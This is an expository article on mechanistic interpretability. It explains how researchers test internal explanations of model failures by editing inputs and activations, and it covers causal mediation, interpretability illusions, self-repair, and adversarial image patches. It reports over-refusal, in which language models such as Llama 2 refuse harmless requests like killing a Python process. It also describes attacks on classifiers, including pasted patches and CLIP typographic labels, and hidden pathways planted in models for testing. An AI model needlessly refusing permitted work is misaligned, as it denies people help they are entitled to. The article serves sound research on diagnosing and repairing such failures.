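# Testing internal explanations of model failures by editing inputs and activations

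## What it means to diagnose a model failure from its internals

A diagnosis of an AI model's failure traces an error to something the model computed while producing it. For example, when an image classifier mislabels a photograph or a chatbot refuses a harmless request, researchers may examine the numbers inside the network and conclude that it treated one thing as another. They can test that conclusion by changing the input to remove the suspected cause, or by changing the internal numbers directly, and checking whether the error goes away. No single study has measured how often diagnoses pass such tests. The evidence consists of case studies and partial counts, and the counts do not all measure the same thing.

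Diagnosing a failure from a model's internals is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. The field exists because developers specify how a network learns but don't write the procedures it learns, so they can't find the one that led to a given error by reading source code.

### Activations, neurons and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Each layer in a stack updates these lists in turn. An activation is the list at one layer and one position, for one input.

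*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the activation after a layer as the sum of the activation before it, the output of the layer's attention module, and the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP transforms each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Since every component adds to the same total, researchers can ask what one component contributed. They can also overwrite the total partway through and run the remaining layers on the altered version.

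A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. Early work looked for neurons that each represented one concept, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons' outputs. Researchers use the term "feature" for a neuron or direction that they take to represent a concept.

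Researchers use the word "feature" in stronger and weaker senses. Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour connected with it. People often call something a feature before anyone has shown that it has this causal effect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the term still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

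### Four tools that produce diagnoses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A person or another language model then labels each direction by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Both steps can go wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million directions. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The dictionary may also lack a concept. SAEs trained on general text mostly had no good direction for refusing harmful requests, but SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

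A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from the text alone. The training objective measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the text is true. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance, but one of them, given a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The descriptions get broad themes right more often than details, and the developers, who have used NLAs in audits before release, recommend them as a quick source of hypotheses to check by other means.

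An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to accept activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive in sentiment. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that another model had been trained to hint at without stating. It succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles do not show how they reach their answers, and they often give wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind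 spots for specific concepts.

An attribution graph maps which features influence which others on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons, and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer Austin. Because a graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the real model and tested it by intervening on the real model. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones made Claude answer Sacramento. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

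### A diagnosis as a chain with two links

In an invented example, a programmer asks an AI assistant, "How do I kill a Python process?", the usual way to ask how to stop a running program. When the assistant refuses, researchers run an SAE on its activations and find a feature labelled "violence" active on the word "kill". They conclude that the assistant mistook a question about software for a question about hurting someone.

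Their diagnosis makes two causal claims, that some property of the input (X) produces an internal state (Z) and that this state produces the failure (Y). In the invented case, X is the word "kill", Z is the activity of the "violence" feature, and Y is the refusal. The diagnosis is wrong if either link in X → Z → Y is false. Sharkey and colleagues make the same distinction for any network component, which can be described by what makes it activate, by what its activation causes, or preferably by both.

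Published diagnoses often take this form. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper he did not write. Their explanation was that the familiar name (X) activated "known answer" features (Z), which suppressed the features that lead the model to say it doesn't know, so the model gave a false citation (Y).

Real models also produce refusals like the one in the invented case. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with unsafe counterparts, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", for example. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts, which the researchers attributed to oversensitivity to certain words. Llama 2 is long out of date, but newer models show the same sensitivity. In *Which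 Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight recent models refused and replaced one suspect word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word instead changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

It is quite plausible that the word "kill" causes the refusal. Even if it does, the diagnosis is still unproved, because it also includes a claim about what happens inside the model between the word and the refusal.

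### Why reading activations establishes neither link

What the researchers in the invented case have observed is a word and an active feature, together, on a prompt that the assistant refused.

A single reading of the activations cannot show that "kill" activates the feature because of its violent sense. The feature might instead respond to the phrase "How do I", or to the sentence as a whole. It might also respond to the ending of anything, including a program, and have its label only because the labeller's examples happened to come from crime reports. In that case, "How do I terminate a Python process?" would activate it just as strongly, and the explanation that the model confused the question with violence would be wrong.

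The claim that the feature causes the refusal may also be wrong, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.5-4B, one of their eight models. They compared activations after adding a harm-related word or a neutral one. At the position of the added word, the difference was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted whether refusals would rise (a rank correlation of about 0.2). At the last positions before the answer starts, the difference had a large component common to many harm words, and its size predicted the change in refusals much better (0.65). A "violence" feature seen on the token "kill" is therefore measured at a position that is less informative about refusals.

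The general problem is older than SAEs. Researchers have long used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this gap in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task where the right answer is known exactly. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection cut it by roughly 1 point.

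The experiment shows that information can be clearly readable in a network even when removing it has no measurable effect. These networks had two layers and one attention head each, so the result does not show how often this gap occurs in large models. The nesting information may still have been used, since further interventions suggested that it helps to compute where attention goes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among SAE features. It ranks the features by how heavily a probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" is to each. Many of the features the probe relied on were readouts that did not drive the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that reading a direction and then adding it to the activations is a stricter test than either step alone.

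Attribution graphs are a partial exception, because their arrows are already claims about influence. But those claims are about the replacement model and may not hold in the original. When Lindsey and colleagues activated "unknown name" features on a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they expected the model to refuse, but it did not.

### Prediction, repair and training cause

People also say they "understand" a failure when they can predict it, fix it or say where it came from. A correct diagnosis is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these.

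Predicting an error requires only a correlation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites work in which a linear model, trained on a language model's hidden states, predicted whether the language model's answer was correct. Such a predictor can flag an error without explaining it. That may be enough for monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues note that a detector that cannot distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it will still help to catch those mechanisms. A diagnosis, however, has to distinguish the two. In the invented case, predicting every refusal from the activations would not show whether the "violence" feature helped cause any of them.

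Researchers can diagnose a failure correctly without being able to repair it, and they can repair it without a correct diagnosis. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled one. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, tested whether easy-to-make measurements could predict when editing the computation located behind a failure would work better than training the model to imitate corrections. None of the measurements it tried could do so.

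A repair can also succeed without any diagnosis. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a version of Llama 2 that refused the question "How can I kill a Python process?" after standard fine-tuning. The fix, which did not require knowing which feature had been active on "kill", was to include a short reflection on the request before the answer in every training example. The model then treated the question as one about programming and answered it.

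Interpretation sometimes leads to a fix. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites models built to reason through concepts that experts have named beforehand. One such model graded knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and its performance improved significantly when experts corrected the intermediate concepts. However, its designers had made its answer depend on those concepts, whereas a feature found afterwards in an ordinary network may not affect the answer.

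Tracing an error to training data can explain how the model acquired it, while a diagnosis concerns what happens inside the model on a given input. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to harmful training examples whose wording is partly innocent. Even without the openly harmful words, the remaining phrases in such an example can still trigger refusals. In the models' hidden states, harmless questions that the models refused were closer to these phrases than harmless questions that they answered. This history could explain how an assistant came to refuse questions about Python processes, but it would be compatible with several different internal routes from the word "kill" to the refusal.

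Knowing how a failure arises inside a model can help researchers find what in training led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the team to suspect, and later find, training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Finding these examples made the diagnosis more believable, but did not test whether that internal representation caused the switch.

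## What input edits and activation edits can each show

Researchers can test a diagnosis of the form X → Z → Y with an input edit or an activation edit. An input edit changes X and leaves the rest of the prompt or image alone. An activation edit changes Z while the model runs, for example by removing a feature or replacing its value with the one it had in another run. An input edit alone cannot show that the effect passes through Z, because changing X might affect Y by another internal route. An activation edit alone cannot show that Z arises on real inputs in the way the diagnosis claims, because the researchers set its value themselves.

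### Four tests of one diagnosis

In the invented example of the refused question about a Python process, the researchers can first replace "kill" with "stop" and count refusals. If most of the refusals disappear, the word was a cause of them. This doesn't show which property of the word mattered, especially if the replacement also changed the tone of the request, or whether the "violence" feature was involved. Any rewording might have had the same effect, so the researchers also need a control edit of similar size that should make no difference if the diagnosis is right, such as replacing "Python" with "Java".

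They can also measure the feature's activity on the edited prompt. If the feature is as active on "stop" as it was on "kill", its activity does not depend on the word "kill", and the link from X to Z is false. If its activity falls, the link holds for this pair of prompts, but the feature may still have no influence on the answer.

The researchers can test whether the feature has any influence by turning it down while the model runs, with the prompt unchanged. A drop in refusals shows that the answer depends on the feature in this context, but not what activated the feature. Adding the feature to an unrelated prompt, a form of steering, gives weaker evidence. It can show that the feature is able to cause refusals, but not that it caused this one.

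The size of the activation edit also matters. Suppose "kill" raises the feature from 2 to 3, and the refusals stop only when researchers force it down to −10. The feature can change the answer, but the increase from "kill" is far too small to explain the refusals. A fairer test lowers the feature only to 2, its value on "stop".

The remaining test combines the two kinds of edit. The researchers replace "kill" with "stop" but hold the feature at the value they recorded on the original prompt. If the refusals come back, that value is enough to produce them even without the word "kill". This method is called activation patching, which means copying recorded values from one run into another.

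The table lists the possible combinations of results when researchers set Z only to values it takes on one of the two prompts.

| Replace X: does the failure stop? | Replace X: does Z change? | Turn Z down: does the failure stop? | Replace X but hold Z: does the failure return? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Does not apply | This failure does not need X |
| Yes | No | No, as Z has nowhere to move | No, for the same reason | X matters, but not through Z |
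| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Z carries the effect of X, as the diagnosis claims |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The failure needs Z and also something else that X supplies |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Z is enough to cause the failure, but so is another route |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Z is probably a by-product |

If replacing the word (X) does not stop the refusals, the feature (Z) may still be causing them, with some other part of the prompt activating it.

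### How much of the effect passes through the feature

Real models rarely give yes-or-no results, because the same prompt can produce a refusal in one sampled response and an answer in the next. Researchers therefore compare behaviour rates. The behaviour rate P(Y | x) is the share of sampled responses to prompt x that show the failure. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the edited one, and z(x) the value that Z takes on the original. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes, then gives two quantities:

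Total effect = P(Y | x) − P(Y | x′)

Indirect effect = P(Y | x′ with Z set to z(x)) − P(Y | x′)

The total effect is the change that the input edit makes. The indirect effect is how much of the failure returns when researchers keep the edited prompt and restore only Z. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) applies both quantities to language models, but measures the model's relative preference between two answers instead of a failure rate. Some papers use these terms differently. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), for example, "total effect" means the result of changing a component of the model rather than the prompt.

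Suppose that the researchers in the invented case sample 30 responses under each of four conditions.

| Prompt | "Violence" feature | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Unedited | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | Unedited | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| "How do I kill a Java process?" (control edit) | Unedited | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | Restored to its value on "kill" | 20 of 30 (67%) |

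The total effect is 24/30 − 2/30, or about 73 percentage points. The indirect effect is 20/30 − 2/30, or 60 points. About 82 percent (60/73) of the word's effect therefore appears to pass through the feature. The control edit changed the refusal rate by only 3 points.

With only 30 responses per condition, the estimates are imprecise. The standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/30), or about 7 points for the original prompt. The approximate 95 percent intervals are 73 ± 17 points for the total effect and 60 ± 19 points for the indirect effect. Their ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 110 percent. A ratio above 100 percent would mean that restoring the feature caused more refusals than the original prompt did. The control result is 3 ± 21 points, so replacing "Python" might have a moderate effect. With 300 responses per condition and the same rates, the interval for the ratio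 would narrow to about 82 ± 9 percent.

These intervals cover only the randomness in sampling responses to one set of prompts. Sampling more responses to the same question would not show whether the diagnosis also holds for another, such as "How do I kill a background job?"

The 13 points that did not return could be due to chance, since they amount to four responses out of 30. Even with unlimited data, a shortfall would not necessarily be another route's share, because two routes can interact, so their shares need not add up to the total effect. If the model refuses only when two features are both active, restoring either one alone recovers none of the effect, and turning either one down removes all of it.

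### What makes an edit a fair test

Testing causes by changing them has a long history in philosophy. Manipulability theories hold, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X would be a way of changing Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents intervention as a better basis for these theories than free human action, which some earlier versions relied on.

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward gave conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable. It must set the variable's value, override whatever normally determines that value, affect the outcome only through the variable, and be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. If replacing "kill" also makes a request more polite, the edit might affect refusals through politeness, which would violate the third condition. Activation edits seem closer to the ideal because software can overwrite any number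 in a network exactly, but doing so can trigger computations that no real prompt triggers. The answer may then change for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a related standard, mutual manipulability, for deciding whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour. Changing the part must change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change the part. Neuroscientists test the first requirement by stimulating a brain region and watching what the animal does, and the second by giving the animal a task and recording from the region. The equivalent tests for the "violence" feature are turning it down and reading it on edited prompts. But mutual manipulability does not require the combined test, so a feature could satisfy it and still carry little of the word's effect.

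Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, turns such tests into a score. Researchers write a simple causal model of the task, with variables such as "the request is violent", and match each variable to a part of the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) counts a variable as a faithful summary of a part if intervening on either has the same effect. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts. A score of 100 percent means that the simple model describes the network faithfully for the patches tried (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*).

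The part of the network can be a direction in the activations rather than a neuron or a layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from Geiger and colleagues, finds such a direction through training. It adjusts the direction until copying the value along it from one run into another changes the answer as the simple model predicts. DAS can therefore find concepts spread over many neurons, but it also selects directions because they pass the test.

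### How an activation edit can support a false diagnosis

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the answer as predicted even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. They illustrated this with a small network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂, which could affect the output, is dormant since it is always zero.

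Suppose that a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as an input of 5 would have given. The patch produced this output by using the variation in a disconnected value, h₁, to change a dormant one, h₂, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that the direction stores the input.

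They then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task called indirect object identification, where the model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while patching the layer's entire activation increased it by 8 percent. The reduction fell to 13.5 percent when they removed the component of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, which should not matter if the direction really carries the signal. The same check on a direction in the residual stream lowered its effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

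Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" and showed that h₃, the value everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network, fails the same check. The output weights also map part of the h₃ direction to zero. After removing that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80 percent of its effect. Wu and colleagues also regarded the GPT-2 result as a failed search. Patching the MLP direction flipped the answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while their own work routinely produced much higher scores, such as about 85 percent on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter without flipping the answer alone.

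The reply shows that the check can reject a good direction, but the discrepancy between the direction and the whole layer remains. That discrepancy is the stronger reason to doubt that the layer normally passes information about which name came first to the rest of the model. Wu and colleagues would call the direction a fact about how the network distributes information, which could be true even if the direction has no net role on real sentences.

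Later work treats the illusion as one case of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common activation edits, including DAS and replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produce activations unlike those that real inputs produce. This can happen even when an edit combines parts of natural activations. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point about 1.4r from the centre, outside the disc.

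Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. An edit that works through a normally silent pathway can support the claim that a feature is able to control refusals, but not the claim that it caused a refusal on an ordinary prompt.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits work for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters so that they could identify such edits. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed exactly which edits depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons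 outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on the pathways. On a grammar task, choosing between "is" and "are", the share ranged from under 1 percent to 76 percent, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Checking whether the patched activation looked natural did not help identify these successes. On the pronoun task, patched activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the success depended on a planted pathway than when it was genuine.

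These percentages apply only when a convenient hidden pathway exists, so they don't measure how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models, using a test that forces later neurons back into their normal range and measures how much of the decision disappears. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits depended on abnormal neuron values. This is reassuring only about pathways that drive neurons out of range. When planted pathways did so, the test had caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes, but it caught at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

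Tanyel and Ayvaz found a much more common discrepancy in unmodified models. They compared the effect of patching each direction that DAS learned with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Across six small models, patching the learned direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one verb in a movie review, for example, patching the whole activation produced 9 percent of the total effect, while patching the learned direction produced 86 percent.

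Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole because the rest has an opposing effect. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole activation, and in the three-value network they do so exactly. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. Patching h₃ adds 4 to the output, patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ adds 4, and patching their difference subtracts 4. On real inputs, the last two changes always occur together, so their effects cancel. DAS usually trains with an objective that rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that leave out the opposing parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess effect disappeared.

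In the invented diagnosis, the researchers found the "violence" feature with an SAE, which does not choose its directions for their effect on refusals. This removes one source of exaggeration, but setting a single feature can still produce an unnatural activation. A simple check is to copy the whole activation at the same place from the "kill" run into the "stop" run. If that brought back only 10 refusals while restoring the feature alone brought back 20, the 82 percent figure would overstate how much of the word's effect normally passes through that place.

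### How an activation edit can count against a true diagnosis

Removing a component that contributes to a model's answer can have little effect, because later components compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they did this to a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the support the model's answer had lost. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally reduce support for the leading answer reduced it less once that answer had lost support.

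Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text when they replaced the output of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They measured self-repair as the difference between what a head directly adds to the correct word's score and how far the score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, changes later in the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between words and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30 percent of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation and so amplifies whatever remains after the edit.

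A central component can look irrelevant when other components compensate for its removal. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help write the correct name in the indirect object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

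Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation in the intact model and the same lack of effect when removed alone. They therefore remove the known heads first, then look for components whose removal now has a larger effect. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

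Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that models repair damage by switching on a backup. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, where one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They reduced these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value through zero to the value it has for the opposite answer, instead of deleting it. The contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly in a straight line from the start, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Of these 68, 52 opposed the verdict, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. On this account, the opposition is present before any edit, and removing a component only reduces it.

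This explains some, but perhaps not all, of the earlier findings. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose effect on words for truth and falsity could be read from the weights, so the ratio of counterweights to other directions may not be typical. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line pattern. They also traced at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in their task to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30 percent on ordinary text.

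The amount of compensation also depends on the model and the edit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports experiments that removed half of the eligible attention heads at once. Average compensation was positive, but smaller in larger models, when the removed heads included many that retrieve information from the text. It was around zero when the heads were chosen at random.

Even if the "violence" feature caused the refusals, turning it down might leave 20 of the 24 in place, and a researcher who ran only that test would reject a correct diagnosis. Restoring the feature on the "stop" prompt is less vulnerable to this problem because it removes nothing that backup features could replace. Any counterweights that respond to the restored feature also responded to it on the original prompt, so the total effect already includes their influence. If turning the feature down has little effect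 but restoring it brings the refusals back, the researchers can look for backups by turning down several features together.

### Why several mechanisms can fit the same results

Even a complete set of positive results does not identify a single mechanism. The three-value network can be described as copying the input to the output through h₃, or as copying the input twice and subtracting one copy, since x = x − x + x. Wu and colleagues point out that both descriptions are valid. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the small network makes their misleading direction play the role of h₃. But they argue that a comparable change in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components, so the resulting description would be less natural.

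The problem gets worse when researchers allow more complicated ways of matching variables to activations. Liu and Chen cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm, even, in principle, a network with random weights. The proof relies on a non-linear mapping and on assumptions about the network, so some matches can still be meaningful, but a high interchange score is weaker evidence when the researchers had more freedom in choosing the mapping.

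The same difficulty arises in a simpler form in ordinary diagnoses. The "violence" feature might feed a second feature for harmful requests at the end of the prompt, which then produces the refusal. Restoring either feature could bring back 60 points, or 82 percent of the effect. The two percentages could not be added, because both would come from the same route, measured at two places. Two teams could each report a successful test and give different accounts of where the model went wrong, and both could be partly right.

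The feature's label may also be wrong. Restoring the "violence" feature in the worked example would have the same result if the feature responded to the ending of anything, because the edit tests the effect of the feature's activation, not the accuracy of its label. Distinguishing the two explanations requires other prompts. "How do I terminate a Python process?" should activate a feature for endings, and a description of a fight that never uses the word "kill" should activate one for violence.

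A failed prediction does not always show what was wrong. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers may then need a better account of what the component does or a better way of dividing the network into components. For instance, if the feature were active on both the software question and the fight, its label might be too narrow, or the SAE might have merged two features that the model uses separately. Turning the feature down on both prompts would not show which explanation is right, because if two features had been merged, the edit would turn both down at once.

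## Image classifiers: predicted errors tested by changing the picture

Researchers first used edits to test diagnoses of model failures in image classifiers, where they can paste an object into a photograph and see whether the label changes. Most of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "grey whale" and "frying pan".

The early tests worked in the opposite direction from the example of the refused Python question. Researchers looked for a feature that seemed to serve two purposes, predicted an error that nobody had yet seen, and tried to produce it by adding an object to a photograph. If the predicted error appears, the object can cause it. This does not show whether the effect passes through the feature, and few of these studies edited activations to find out.

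### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, which won an ImageNet contest in 2014. They recorded one activation from a random position in each of a million photographs and arranged the activations on a map so that similar ones were close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly that average. To estimate how much an average activation h supports a class, they multiplied h by the rate at which the class's score changes with h. This estimate is approximate because it treats the later layers as linear.

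The researchers also used the atlas to compare two classes, sorting activations by which class they favoured. One activation that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" had a picture that resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In a late layer, it supported "baseball" more than any other class. The researchers inferred that one detector responded to both, so adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should push the classifier towards "great white shark". When they pasted a small baseball into such a photograph, the top label became "great white shark", and with a larger ball it became "baseball".

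The result with the small ball is more informative, because a network that simply recognised the ball would answer "baseball". There would also be no particular reason to expect "shark" if the ball only hid part of the whale.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each of their class pairs on 1,000 training photographs. The label changed to the predicted class in about two out of five photographs, or one out of two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did more than cover up evidence for the original class. A plain white ball would have been a more exact control for the baseball, because it would have shown whether the stitching mattered.

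The researchers chose the class pairs by hand. They report that some comparisons yielded no such patches and that some of the atlas's pictures had no effect when pasted. The two-in-five figure is therefore the share of photographs whose classification changed under selected patches, and it doesn't measure how many diagnoses were right.

One of their examples also fits a different explanation. Pasting noodles into photographs of frying pans pushed the label towards "wok", though less effectively than the other patches did. They suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, the network had learned a real association rather than mistaking noodles for something else. Pasting in noodles cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same change of label.

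### Edits derived from neuron descriptions

With an atlas, a person has to decide from the pictures what a detector responds to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step for a network that recognises scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had marked the pixels showing each of about 1,100 concepts, and noted where each neuron was in the top 0.5 percent of its activity. They then searched for formulas that combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to match those places as closely as possible. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the neuron and the formula cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

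For one neuron, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", with an IoU of 0.16. If the neuron and the formula each covered 100 pixels, this score would mean they shared only about 28. The average across neurons was lower, at 0.099, even with formulas of up to ten concepts. The formulas matched the neurons only loosely, but they were precise enough to use for choosing edits.

The neurons were in the last layer before the class scores, so Mu and Andreas could read each neuron's direct contribution to a class from a single connection weight. Linking a feature to an answer is much harder in the middle of a network. The neuron for water that isn't blue, for example, raised the score for "swimming hole", and turning the water blue changed the label to "grotto". Another neuron raised the score for "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed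 the label from "corridor" to "clean room".

They showed four such scenes and gave no success rate over a larger set of photographs. They also tried the edited pictures on three other networks trained on the same data. Blue water had a similar effect in many of them, which they took as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo produced "clean room" only in the network they had examined.

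The igloo result better supports an explanation specific to that network. An error that recurs in networks with different neurons is a more robust fact about behaviour, but there is less reason to attribute it to any particular neuron. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof.

### Written labels that fool CLIP

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learned to read words in pictures while learning to match pictures with captions from the internet. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits co-author Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing this and proposing written labels as an attack.

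OpenAI found neurons in an image classifier that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. It describes one "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog should therefore push the classifier's label towards "piggy bank", and it did in OpenAI's demonstration.

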